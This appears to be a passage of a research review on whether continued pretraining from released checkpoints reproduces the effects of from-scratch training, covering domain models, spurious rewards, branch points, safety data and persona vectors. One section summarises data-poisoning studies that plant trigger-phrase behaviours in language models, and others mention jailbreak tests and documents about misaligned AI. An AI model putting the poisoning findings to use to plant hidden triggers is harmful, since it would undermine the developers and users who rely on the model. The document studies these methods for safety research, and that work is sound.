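For the 30-million-token subset, introducing the data later worked better than spreading the same amount over the whole run. A 1% share of 20 billion tokens is 200 million tokens, or about seven passes through the subset. The researchers also tried a 0.1% share of the full 200 billion tokens, which is also 200 million tokens.

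The main experiment has no such match. It compares exposure at both early and late stages with late exposure alone, so it shows that early exposure adds something the last stage cannot supply. It does not test whether early exposure alone beats late exposure alone, which is closer to what a researcher needs to know before substituting one design for the other.

Early exposure also mattered more when the specialist text was unlike the rest of the training data. The researchers tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with 160-million-parameter models. When they cut the share of Japanese in the general text from 10% to 0.1%, the gain from early exposure to translated sentences rose from about 2% to 5%. In the music experiments, the gain increased with model size up to 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested. A pilot study on a small model could therefore underestimate the gain that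 continued pretraining misses.

### Earlier comparisons in medicine and climate science

Biomedical researchers compared the two designs years earlier. *BioBERT* (2019) describes a model that started from the weights of BERT, a general language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and continued training on biomedical articles. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, instead trained PubMedBERT from scratch on biomedical abstracts. On their collection of 13 biomedical datasets, BERT scored 76.1, BioBERT 80.3 and PubMedBERT 81.2. Continued pretraining achieved about 84% of PubMedBERT's improvement over BERT. More than half of PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT comes from one dataset with 20 test items, so even that small difference is doubtful.

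When Gu and colleagues gave a continued model a biomedical vocabulary, it scored 80.0, no better than BioBERT, while a model trained from scratch with half the computation scored 80.2. They had thought BioBERT's inherited vocabulary was a serious handicap because it splits a drug name such as naloxone into four meaningless pieces, but PubMedBERT's lead may instead come mainly from using all of its computation on biomedical text. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar debate for French, in which a continued medical model was competitive with one trained from scratch while using a fraction of the computation.

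A comparison on climate science favored early training by a wider margin, but the model trained early on climate text also received about three times as much of it. In *ClimateGPT*, Thulke, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 320 billion tokens. One trained on climate text during pretraining and the other only afterwards. The early model trained on 13 billion tokens of climate text, counting repeats, and scored 46.2 on a weighted average of climate tests. The late model trained on 4.2 billion and scored 42.1. Both scored about 17% on a five-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would give 20%, so that test could not distinguish between them.

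Thulke and colleagues judged the difference too small to justify training from scratch. They also continued pretraining Meta's released 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. It scored 77.1 after 157 more GPU-hours, compared with about 14,000 GPU-hours for each of their own models. For a developer who wants a good climate model, the choice of starting model mattered far more than when the model trained on climate text.

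Such a head start may not make continued pretraining the better choice at every compute budget. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) compared training a model for one language from scratch with continuing from a multilingual checkpoint, and found that the more efficient choice depends on the compute available.

### Newer web text

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can keep a model up to date without retraining it from scratch. They used 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first month, then continued training it on each later month in turn. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, roughly one for every two years, each on all the months up to its cutoff date.

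The best continued runs used 440 billion tokens in total, while the seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as much. With half of each month's training devoted to replay and a peak learning rate that declined over the months, continued training matched the retrained series on older web text to within about 0.001 in loss. Its average loss on text from the current month was 0.021 lower than the retrained series'. This is partly because the continued model received an update every month, while a retrained model could be almost two years out of date.

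Continued training compares less favorably with retraining when both use the same number of tokens. A continued run of 220 billion tokens had a loss on older text 0.028 higher than the retrained series. On 22 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the best continued model scored 50.1% after 440 billion tokens, while the last retrained model scored 50.6% after 220 billion. Results also varied by subject. Several continued models predicted documentation for PyTorch, a newer library, better than the retrained series did, but all of them were worse on the older library NumPy.

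Li and colleagues suggest that the 2013 starting point may have limited the continued models. Training that model further on all the later months mixed together gave a score of 49.9%, still slightly below the model trained from scratch. This is some evidence that a checkpoint's early training has a lasting effect, although the difference is small. Their experiment compares the quality of the finished models, not the effects of particular changes to the data. Two designs can produce equally good models and still give different estimates of how a particular set of documents affects them.

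### Inserted facts and planted behaviors

Recency bias may also inflate the effect of continued pretraining on individual facts. Bordt and Pawelczyk spread benchmark questions and their correct answers through a from-scratch training run. The model's accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on questions that appeared four times, and by 19 points on those that appeared 144 times. The model had forgotten most of what it learned from the four appearances, which would probably have had a larger effect at the very end of the run.

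Before the full run, the same researchers used short continued pretraining runs to check whether their ten experiments would interfere with each other. They found almost no interference, and the full run reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies. This supports using continued pretraining to screen for large problems, but it does not test whether the two designs agree on the size of an effect.

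Studies of planted documents come closer to measuring dispositions, because they test what a model does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied documents that teach a model to behave abnormally when a certain phrase appears. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They also resumed training from checkpoints of the openly released Pythia models, partly to see whether resuming approximates a full run well. In both designs, the attack's success depended much more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training text.

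The two designs produced the same general pattern, which is encouraging, but Souly and colleagues planted a different behavior in each, so the experiments cannot show whether the same documents would have had equally strong or lasting effects in both. In the resumed runs, the planted behavior took hold about equally easily at early, middle and late checkpoints, which suggests that earlier training does little to protect a model against a narrow new behavior. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the planted behavior.

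### From test loss to dispositions

A lower loss on a kind of text means that the model predicts that text better, but not necessarily that it is more likely to act as the text describes. If a model's loss is 1.5, a 2% reduction raises the probability of a typical correct token by about 3%. That improvement could come from vocabulary, formatting or subject matter and leave the model's behavior unchanged. A small change in probability could also change which of two actions the model takes, if they had been almost equally likely.

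Loss is an imperfect guide even to knowledge. When Thulke and colleagues raised the learning rate in continued pretraining, their models' loss on climate text improved but their scores on the benchmarks got worse. The problem is greater for dispositions, because the direction of the training data's effect is uncertain. More chemistry text will almost always make a model better at predicting chemistry, but the effect of Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI may have reversed between the two designs.

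The overfitting explanation also applies poorly to studies of dispositions. It concerns small collections that a model trains on many times, but researchers in this area can often generate enough documents to avoid repetition. Repetition also cannot explain the early arm's lead in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, because both arms trained on each reflection only once.

The effect of overlap with earlier training is more likely to carry over. If early exposure matters most for unfamiliar text, continued pretraining should be a better substitute when the documents resemble the checkpoint's earlier training data than when they introduce an unfamiliar way of thinking or behaving. No one has tested this for dispositions. An experiment could vary how much discussion of AI the general text contains, as the translation experiment varied the amount of Japanese, and measure the models' choices after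 post-training instead of their loss.

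## Choosing a starting model whose training data is known

If the effect of new documents depends on how much similar text a model has already trained on, researchers need to be able to search its training data. They can't do this for many of the most popular downloadable models, because the developers publish the weights but keep the training text private.

### Three grades of openness

The least open releases, which developers usually call "open-weight", consist of weights alone. Anyone can run such a model or train it further, but outsiders can't check whether a particular document was in its training text. A more open release also describes the corpus, such as by listing its sources and their proportions. A researcher might learn from this that a tenth of the text came from forums, but not how many of the posts were about deceptive AI. The most open releases, usually called "fully open",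 also include the text itself, the order in which the model trained on it, and intermediate checkpoints.

Ettinger and colleagues class Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 as open-weight. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen models were trained on up to 36 trillion tokens, but this doesn't change the classification because readers can't tell from a total which documents were included. Olmo 3, Apertus, Marin and Pythia are all fully open, so none of the six families belongs in the middle grade, between open-weight and fully open.

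| Family | Training text | Intermediate checkpoints | Worth knowing before an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Private | No | Base and assistant versions available |
| Qwen 3 | Private | No | No base model at 32 billion parameters |
| Olmo 3 | Public | Yes, all of them | Midtraining text includes instructions and reasoning |
| Apertus | Public | Yes | Version 1.5 is itself a continued model |
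| Marin | Public | Yes, many | Training text includes question-and-answer data |
| Pythia | Public | Yes | Text dates from 2020 or earlier; weaker models |

Olmo 3 is probably the most convenient of these. Its developers released the exact mixes they trained on, along with smaller samples of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining, which can readily supply text for control arms and replay. In March 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) added Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-parameter family with a different architecture.

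A group of Swiss public institutions trained Apertus 1.0 from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. Their report, *Apertus* (2025), lists intermediate checkpoints and scripts for reproducing the training data among the released materials. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining on 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger, partly to add images and audio. A text-only experiment would be easier to interpret if it started from version 1.0.

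Marin, an open laboratory that began at Stanford, shares its code, data and experiments, including its mistakes, as the work happens. Its newest model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. According to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026), everything needed to reproduce it is public. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is older and smaller, but its developers published tools for reconstructing the order of its training text.

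A model's training data is fully known only if the starting model's data is known too. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a search agent whose developers released their own data and code but started from an open-weight model. A researcher could read everything the developers added and still not know what most of the agent's training text contained.

Open data can still contain material a researcher wants to avoid. Besides example instructions, the Olmo 3 midtraining mix includes step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so the finished base model has already trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text. Unlike with Qwen, a researcher can find and count this text and, if necessary, start from a checkpoint saved before midtraining.

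### What a control arm can and cannot remove

Suppose a researcher takes a model whose original training data is private and continues pretraining it on documents about well-behaved AI systems. The model may already have trained on similar stories, essays about AI safety, chatbot transcripts, instruction data, or even the test questions. If so, the researcher would report the effect of more exposure as the effect of a first exposure.

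A control arm removes part of this problem. The continued effect, Y(θ, C′) − Y(θ, C), leaves out whatever earlier training contributed to both arms equally, such as a low rate of misaligned answers before the experiment began. But the effect still depends on the checkpoint θ. Two invented models show the difference:

| Similar text in earlier training | Control arm | Treated arm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
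| Very little | 45% misaligned | 20% misaligned | −25 points |
| A great deal | 24% misaligned | 19% misaligned | −5 points |

Each effect is correct for the model it was measured on. A researcher who wants to know how the documents would affect a model that has not seen similar text needs the first figure. But if the starting model's training corpus is private, the researcher cannot directly check whether the model has already seen such text.

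Earlier training can also make the effect larger. A model might have a tendency that almost any further training brings out, or memorized test answers that it produces more readily after a change in format. The effect would then exist only because of the earlier text. Both arms share that text, so comparing them would not reveal that the effect depends on it.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

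The best-documented case of this problem comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers to mathematics problems and rewards the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers by coin flip instead, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones raised it by 29.1.

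The same random and wrong rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse. Many teams worked only with Qwen, and they could easily have credited a new training method with an improvement that random rewards would also have produced.

A control arm would have helped them. Correct rewards appear to add 29.1 points over the starting model, but they add only 7.7 over a random-reward control. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this kind of control. However, the control does not explain where the other 21.4 points came from, and a team with a single model would not learn that they disappear in other model families.

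Shao and colleagues traced the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write solutions as Python code without running it. Before the extra training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Afterwards it did so in over 90%. In the revised paper, they attribute the change to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. Under random rewards, clipping tends to push the probability back down if it rises above the upper limit and back up if it falls below the lower one. With limits of 20% either way, a token with a probability of 0.5 can cross both, but a token at 0.85 cannot cross the upper one because its probability would have to exceed 1.02. On average, clipping therefore only pushes that token up, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

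Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorized MATH-500, so they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama for 3.8%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, neither reproduced any. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have trained on. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, while random rewards gave no reliable gain.

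Part of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 was recovery from a bad prompt rather than learning, because the official chat format had lowered the Qwen base models' scores. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that ran the original experiment, reports that one irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a reported gain from reinforcement learning should at least exceed the gain from better prompting alone.

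Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) describes similar effects on reasoning puzzles that the models were already good at but that showed no sign of leakage. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues found large gains from random rewards in some runs of an OLMo 2 model on synthetic problems. They compared the checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one saved 5 billion tokens into midtraining, and trained both on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points, while the earlier checkpoint's rose by 2.9.

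The treatment was identical, so this is close to a direct demonstration that the effect depends on the checkpoint. Matching models by their starting scores would not solve the problem either. Mao and colleagues also found two checkpoints that scored 3.5% before training, but with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

In October 2026, more than a year after the first results, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) still listed clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations. If the training corpus had been public, researchers could at least have searched it for the test questions. The developers of Olmo 3 removed passages that matched their benchmarks from the midtraining text. As a check, they then trained the base model with random rewards, and its scores did not improve. This is some evidence that the removal worked,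 although Mao and colleagues' results mean that a gain would not have proved that it had failed.

### Checks that do not need the corpus

Sometimes a researcher has to use an open-weight model, perhaps because no fully open one is capable enough for the test. Wu and colleagues' completion test can check for earlier exposure to any text, including documents about AI. The researcher should run it on the documents or test questions and on comparable, newly written ones. A high score on the old text and a low score on the new is strong evidence of earlier exposure. A low score on both is weaker evidence against it, because a model can learn the ideas in a document without being able to recite it. The researcher can also test for knowledge of those ideas, for instance by having the model continue an essay on why an AI system might hide its goals.

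Repeating the experiment on a model from an unrelated family guards against results that are peculiar to one model. Testing two sizes of Qwen would not be enough, because Shao and colleagues found that models in the same family mostly behaved alike. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Its broad findings in Olmo 3 also held in Apertus, which has a different data mix and training recipe. But unrelated families can still share a confound, because they all draw on the web and some now train on each other's output. For example, Olmo 3's midtraining text includes mathematics that a Qwen model rewrote.

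A third option is a model whose training data predates the discussion under study. Pythia's text predates the release of ChatGPT by about two years, so it contains no ChatGPT transcripts or commentary about them. If the added documents have a similar effect on Pythia and on a recent model, earlier exposure to that material can't be the explanation. If the effects differ, the result is harder to interpret, because Pythia is much less capable. The method suits narrow, recent subjects best, because any checkpoint useful for a behavioral test will already have learned broader ideas such as malice. Stories about machines turning on their makers are older than any language model, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues could already extract persona vectors after 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens.

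### Base models and assistants

A researcher who wants to estimate how altered text would affect a model trained from scratch should start from a base model, because in from-scratch training the altered text comes before post-training. Training a finished assistant on the text reverses that order, so the experiment can't test whether the text's effect would have survived post-training.

The assistant's earlier post-training may also change how it responds to further training. Random rewards clearly improved the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Wu and colleagues found only marginal gains for the assistant version. Adding the persona vectors for malice and flattery changed Olmo 3's behavior less after the stage that trains on better and worse responses. Documents that encourage or discourage such traits might also have less effect on an assistant than on a base model.

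Post-training can also introduce leaked test questions, which are harder to find. According to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), existing detection methods rely on pretraining raising the probability of the text itself, whereas reinforcement learning optimizes only for a reward.

Many researchers still add synthetic documents to finished assistants, for good reasons. It costs much less, the resulting model can answer questions straight away, and few groups could repeat a modern developer's post-training even if they knew every step. Feuer's account of Snowball describes a released assistant that descends from 14 post-trained models, joined by 15 steps of four types. Post-training on a public set of example conversations would only partly reproduce what Meta or Alibaba did. Starting from the assistant is also correct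 when the question is how to change an existing assistant. For other questions, the order of training might matter little, but the Qwen comparison is a reason not to assume so.

A reasonable compromise is to add the documents to a base model and then give both arms short, public post-training. The Olmo 3 release includes more than 2 million example conversations, several times as many as Minder and colleagues used. The assistants will be weaker than the developer's, but the researcher will know what both were trained on.

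## Choosing how early a checkpoint to branch from

After choosing a model family, a researcher has to choose the checkpoint where the altered run branches off from the original. The model keeps everything it learned before that point. Branching early leaves less for the altered text to undo, so the experiment is closer to training from scratch, but the researcher has to repeat most of the original training to get a finished model. Branching late takes less compute, but the model's behavior may already be established.

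### What it costs to finish a branch

If the original run lasted T tokens and the branch starts after b of them, finishing the treated arm costs

(1 − b/T) × cost of the full run

The original run can serve as the control if the researcher resumes it faithfully. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists the GPU-hours for a full run of each model in that family, and the formula gives the compute needed to finish a branch.

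| Pythia model | Full run | Last 21% | Last 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 7,120 GPU-hours | about 1,500 | about 500 |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 33,500 GPU-hours | about 7,000 | about 2,300 |

Branching halfway through training and running to the end saves only half the compute of training from scratch, and a tenfold saving requires branching after 90% of training. Starting from an early checkpoint, training briefly on altered text and then stopping takes much less compute. But this produces an immature model, so it is better suited to studying how a model learns than how a finished assistant behaves.

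To study an assistant, the researcher also has to pay for post-training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) proposes a shortcut called grafting. The researcher trains the base model on the new documents, then adds the resulting change in weights to the developer's existing assistant:

grafted model = assistant + (base model after the documents − base model)

In tests on models of up to 284 billion parameters, grafting produced beliefs as strong as those from training the assistant directly on the documents. It also stayed closer to the result of a proper midtraining run and, on average, more than halved two side effects, one of which was a tendency to treat unrelated invented things as real. However, the change in weights never goes through post-training, so testing a grafted model doesn't directly measure how much of the effect post-training would have erased.

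### Late branches in Pythia

Biderman and colleagues used late branches to test whether the pronouns in the training text affect gender bias. They resumed four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from checkpoints 21 billion tokens before the end of training. The models trained on the same documents in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the researchers also ran a branch that started 63 billion tokens before the end.

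The WinoBias test measured how often a model matched a pronoun to an occupation in line with stereotypes. The change lowered this rate at every model size, and the largest model went from favoring stereotypes to favoring their opposites. Bias also fell on a second test, which compares the probabilities of more and less stereotyped sentences, while general language performance hardly changed. Altering only the last 7% of training was enough to shift an association the models had learned earlier.

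The WinoBias result has a weakness, because a model could score as unbiased without losing any of its associations between gender and occupation. The model had to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun, and a score of 0.5 counted as unbiased, so a model that always chose the feminine pronoun would score about 0.5. That behavior can't easily explain why the largest model went past 0.5 in the other direction, but it could account for some of the improvement in the other models.

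Comparing the two branches of the 1.4-billion-parameter model also can't show whether an earlier start is better, because the earlier branch trained on three times as much altered text and its updates were larger. On Pythia's schedule, the learning rate was about 19% of its peak at the earlier branch point and 11% at the later one.

### Rewriting a batch near the start

Nadkarni and colleagues instead worked near the start of training, within the first 6,000 updates of two OLMo 2 models. They selected test questions, matched documents to them, altered those documents, retrained from the preceding checkpoint and compared the result with the original next checkpoint.

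For facts, the researchers selected questions that the model first answered correctly at one checkpoint and kept answering correctly until a set later one. To suppress learning, they replaced the matching documents in the batch before the first of these checkpoints with unrelated documents from the next batch. To promote it, they moved relevant documents forward from the next batch. Over 96% of the replacements had the same number of tokens as the originals. They kept the original learning rates and document order, and retrained the 1-billion-parameter model for 500 updates and the 7-billion-parameter model for 150. They also tested other questions to check that the change was specific to the targeted ones.

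The first case study concerned simple facts, such as which city is the capital of a country. Replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, 0.5 to 4.7% of the total, made the models less likely to learn it. But accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than if the model had always given the most common answer for that type of fact. Replacing every document that mentioned either half suppressed learning completely, but this meant replacing 17 to 44% of the documents. In both cases, accuracy on untargeted questions barely changed. The models evidently learned these facts from more than just the documents that mentioned both halves, perhaps including text in earlier batches.

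The second study repeated the pronoun experiment in both directions, but only in documents that mentioned professions for which a model showed bias. The pronoun swaps changed 0.4 to 0.7% of the tokens, yet they reduced the bias in both models, whether the stereotype was male or female. The models had to identify which profession a pronoun referred to, so a general preference for feminine pronouns could not have produced the result. The samples were small, with only 18 and 29 pairs of test sentences for the larger model.

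The third study used multiple-choice questions, which often have no pair of names to search for, so it ranked documents by relevance with BM25, a standard keyword-search method, and replaced the top 1,000 for each question. The table shows accuracy on questions the model had just learned, with and without those documents. It also shows accuracy on questions the model would normally learn at the next checkpoint, with and without relevant documents added early.

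| Questions | Model size | Just learned: original text | Just learned: documents removed | Not yet learned: original text | Not yet learned: documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
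| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

A second search method, which compares numerical representations of the texts, found fewer relevant documents and had smaller effects. GPT-5 classified 10% to 61% of sampled matches as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and method. Poor matching may therefore partly explain the modest effects.

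### Why the original checkpoint can be a misleading control

The columns for the original text give a reason for caution about the last step of the recipe. The researchers chose the "just learned" questions because the model got them right at that checkpoint, so its score on them was 100% by definition. When they repeated the same training on the same text, the average score was only 78 to 90%. They attribute the variation to noise from splitting the computation across GPUs.

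Nadkarni and colleagues compared the altered runs with the average of three to five reruns on the original text. Using the selected checkpoint as the control instead would have exaggerated the effects. With the second search method, the larger model scored 70% on OpenBookQA after the documents were removed, which is 30 points below the selected checkpoint but only 8 below the reruns.

The same problem would arise in a study of dispositions if a researcher selected the questions on which one checkpoint chose the misaligned action. Some of those choices would change in any rerun. The researcher should either rerun the control or use a fixed set of questions chosen independently of the checkpoint's answers.

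### Whether later checkpoints learn less readily

An early branch would have a clear advantage if models became harder to change as training went on. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, using passages about invented people, places and events. They resumed training the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted the passages into the ordinary training text. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, either repeated word for word or paraphrased.

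Each exposure immediately raised the probability of the correct words, but the gain then faded. The immediate gain was not significantly larger at later checkpoints, even when the researchers used the same constant learning rate for all three. The larger model learned more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's earliest checkpoint behaved erratically, so a very early branch may give unstable results.

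The fading followed a regular pattern. If R is the share of the gain that remains, then between t₁ and t₂ updates after its peak

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁)

Each doubling of the number of updates removes about the same share of the original gain. For sentences repeated word for word, the constant a was 0.26 at the earliest checkpoint, 0.25 at the middle one and 0.20 at the latest. Forgetting was slower at the latest checkpoint because the learning rate was lower, and the difference disappeared when the rates were equal. A comparison of branch points on the original schedule therefore partly reflects differences in learning rate.

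Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, were more pessimistic about late checkpoints. They measured how widely a model draws on the knowledge stored in its weights and found that it relies on a narrower set of sources as pretraining goes on. As the range narrowed, models became worse at learning and retaining new knowledge. Making the inactive sources more active improved both, which suggests that the narrowing is a cause of the decline. Both studies found that later checkpoints are no better at learning facts, but their results differ on whether those checkpoints are worse.

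Neither study tests how hard it is to replace an existing behavior, because the models had learned little that conflicted with the invented facts. The same is true of the planted behaviors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The Pythia experiment is more relevant because the models already had the bias, and it shows that training from a late checkpoint can change at least some existing behaviors.

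The fading also limits what we can learn about a finished model from a short early branch. Nadkarni and colleagues measured their effects immediately after the altered batch, when almost all of pretraining was still to come. The model would learn many of the suppressed facts from later documents anyway, and an added fact would fade unless later text repeated it.

### Starting safety data after 0, 20 or 60% of pretraining

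In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and introduced safety data after 0, 20 or 60% of pretraining. Every model trained on the full 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. In some runs the researchers also scattered a special marker through harmful text. Before the safety data began, the models trained only on text that had passed a safety filter, and a control model trained on filtered text throughout.

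They generated answers with ordinary sampling from the most likely next tokens and with SafeBeam. SafeBeam develops ten candidate answers at once and drops the half for which the model gives the harm marker the highest probability of coming next.

| Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Base model and assistant, ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% |
| Assistant after fine-tuning on mathematics, ordinary sampling | about 20% |
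| All three models, SafeBeam | 0% |
| Optimized jailbreak text, ordinary sampling | no clear difference |
| Optimized jailbreak text, SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |

The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated answers and how they attacked the model. SafeBeam relies on the model recognizing harmful text, which may be why it usually benefited from the longest training with the markers. The researchers hypothesize that ordinary sampling may benefit from a period of general learning first.

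Simple linear classifiers trained to tell safe from harmful text using the models' internal activations worked best on models that had the safety data from the start, especially with the markers. But those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling, so a model can distinguish harmful text more clearly without being less likely to produce it. Starting early did not obviously reduce skill. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when the safety data started at 0% of training, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% for the control.

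As in Pythia, an earlier start also meant more altered text. The safety mix covered 600 billion tokens in the earliest arm and 240 billion in the latest. Sam and colleagues point out that more of the safety mix did not consistently make a model safer, so the amount alone can't explain the results. But the difference in amount could have hidden an advantage of starting late or exaggerated an advantage of starting early. Because the latest start was at 60% of training, the study doesn't show how well a branch in the last tenth would work, which is where most researchers would have to start.

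### When character traits become detectable

Branching before a trait has formed could show how the training text shapes it, rather than only how further training modifies it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for when malice, flattery, rudeness and humor become detectable in Olmo 3. At each of 17 checkpoints, they had the model continue stories about a character described as having the trait or its opposite. They kept the coherent answers that showed the intended character, then subtracted the model's average internal activity for one set from that for the other to get a "persona vector". To test the vector, they added it to the model's activity on neutral prompts and measured whether the trait appeared more often.

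The first usable vectors appeared at about 13 billion tokens, and the malice vector already had close to its full effect by then. The humor vector's effect grew much more slowly and was still weak at the end of pretraining. Random directions of the same strength had little effect, so the vectors were not just disrupting the model. Traits may form before 13 billion tokens, because the method only works once the model can write coherent text.

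These results do not mean that a model's dispositions are fixed after 13 billion tokens, because a persona vector is evidence only that the model can represent malice, which doesn't establish a tendency to act maliciously. The early vectors differed considerably from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but adding them to the finished Olmo 3 assistant still brought out the traits. In Apertus, by contrast, malice vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the assistant.

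The released Apertus checkpoints are about 210 billion tokens apart, while those for Olmo 3 are about 4 billion apart. Persona vectors were already present in the first Apertus checkpoint, so researchers can't use the released checkpoints to study how the vectors formed. Even Olmo 3 has only about two saved checkpoints from before the vectors become detectable.

### What counts as an early checkpoint

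A checkpoint can be early as a share of its run and late in the amount of text it has trained on.

| Starting point | Tokens of earlier training | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| First usable persona vectors in Olmo 3 | about 13 billion | 0.22% |
| Sam and colleagues' 20% start | 120 billion | 20% |
| First released Apertus checkpoint | 210 billion | 1.4% |
| Pythia, before the last 21% | 237 billion | 79% |
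| Pythia, before the last 7% | 279 billion | 93% |

The first Apertus checkpoint comes from almost the beginning of training as a share of the full run, but its token count is closer to those of Pythia's late branches. Chang and colleagues' "early" checkpoint had also trained on about 13 times as many tokens as Olmo 3 needed for its first persona vectors. Token counts from different models are only roughly comparable, but researchers should report both the token count and the share of training completed and, if possible, test whether the checkpoint already shows the trait they want to study.

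For research on how a trait first forms, a short from-scratch run may be better than any released checkpoint. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 13 billion tokens takes about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations, around a fortieth of the compute for one of Tice and colleagues' full pretraining runs. A run of this size is enough to test whether altered text changes the first persona vectors, but it can't show how a finished assistant would behave.

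In research on finished models, a second branch point can provide some evidence of whether branching earlier would have changed the result, which a single branch point can't show. With the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, finishing one treated arm from 50% of training and another from 90% would take about 4,300 GPU-hours, compared with 7,120 for a single full run. Both arms should train on the same number of altered documents. Spreading those documents evenly to the end makes them more concentrated in the later branch, while keeping the concentration equal gives the earlier branch longer to forget them. A third arm that branches at 50% but receives the documents only in the last 10% could separate the effect of their timing from that of the branch point. If its effect matches that of the 90% branch, the timing matters more than the branch point. But if the effect keeps growing as the documents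 start earlier, the late branch probably underestimates what training from scratch would show.

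## Resuming the original training run faithfully

Researchers can use the original run as the control for a branch only if the branch resumes training almost as though it had never stopped. The released weights are not enough, because each update also depends on recent gradients, the current learning rate and the next batch of text. If any of these is wrong, the branch will drift from the original run even on identical documents, and researchers could mistake the drift for an effect of the altered documents. A new control with the same faults would cancel most of the error, so exact restoration matters most when researchers want to avoid training one.

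### What to restore besides the weights

| Setting or saved state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Optimizer state | The first updates are too large for many weights |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | Every update is too large or too small |
| Batch size | Gradients are noisier or smoother, and the number of updates per token changes |
| Sequence length | Documents break in different places, and the model has more or less context |
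| Tokenizer | The text turns into token numbers that the model associates with other words |
| Document packing | Documents share a sequence with different neighbors |
| Data order and position | The model repeats or skips text, so the next released checkpoint is no longer a fair control |
| Random seeds | The software shuffles the text or places the new documents differently |
| Numerical precision | Rounding errors change, and training may become unstable |

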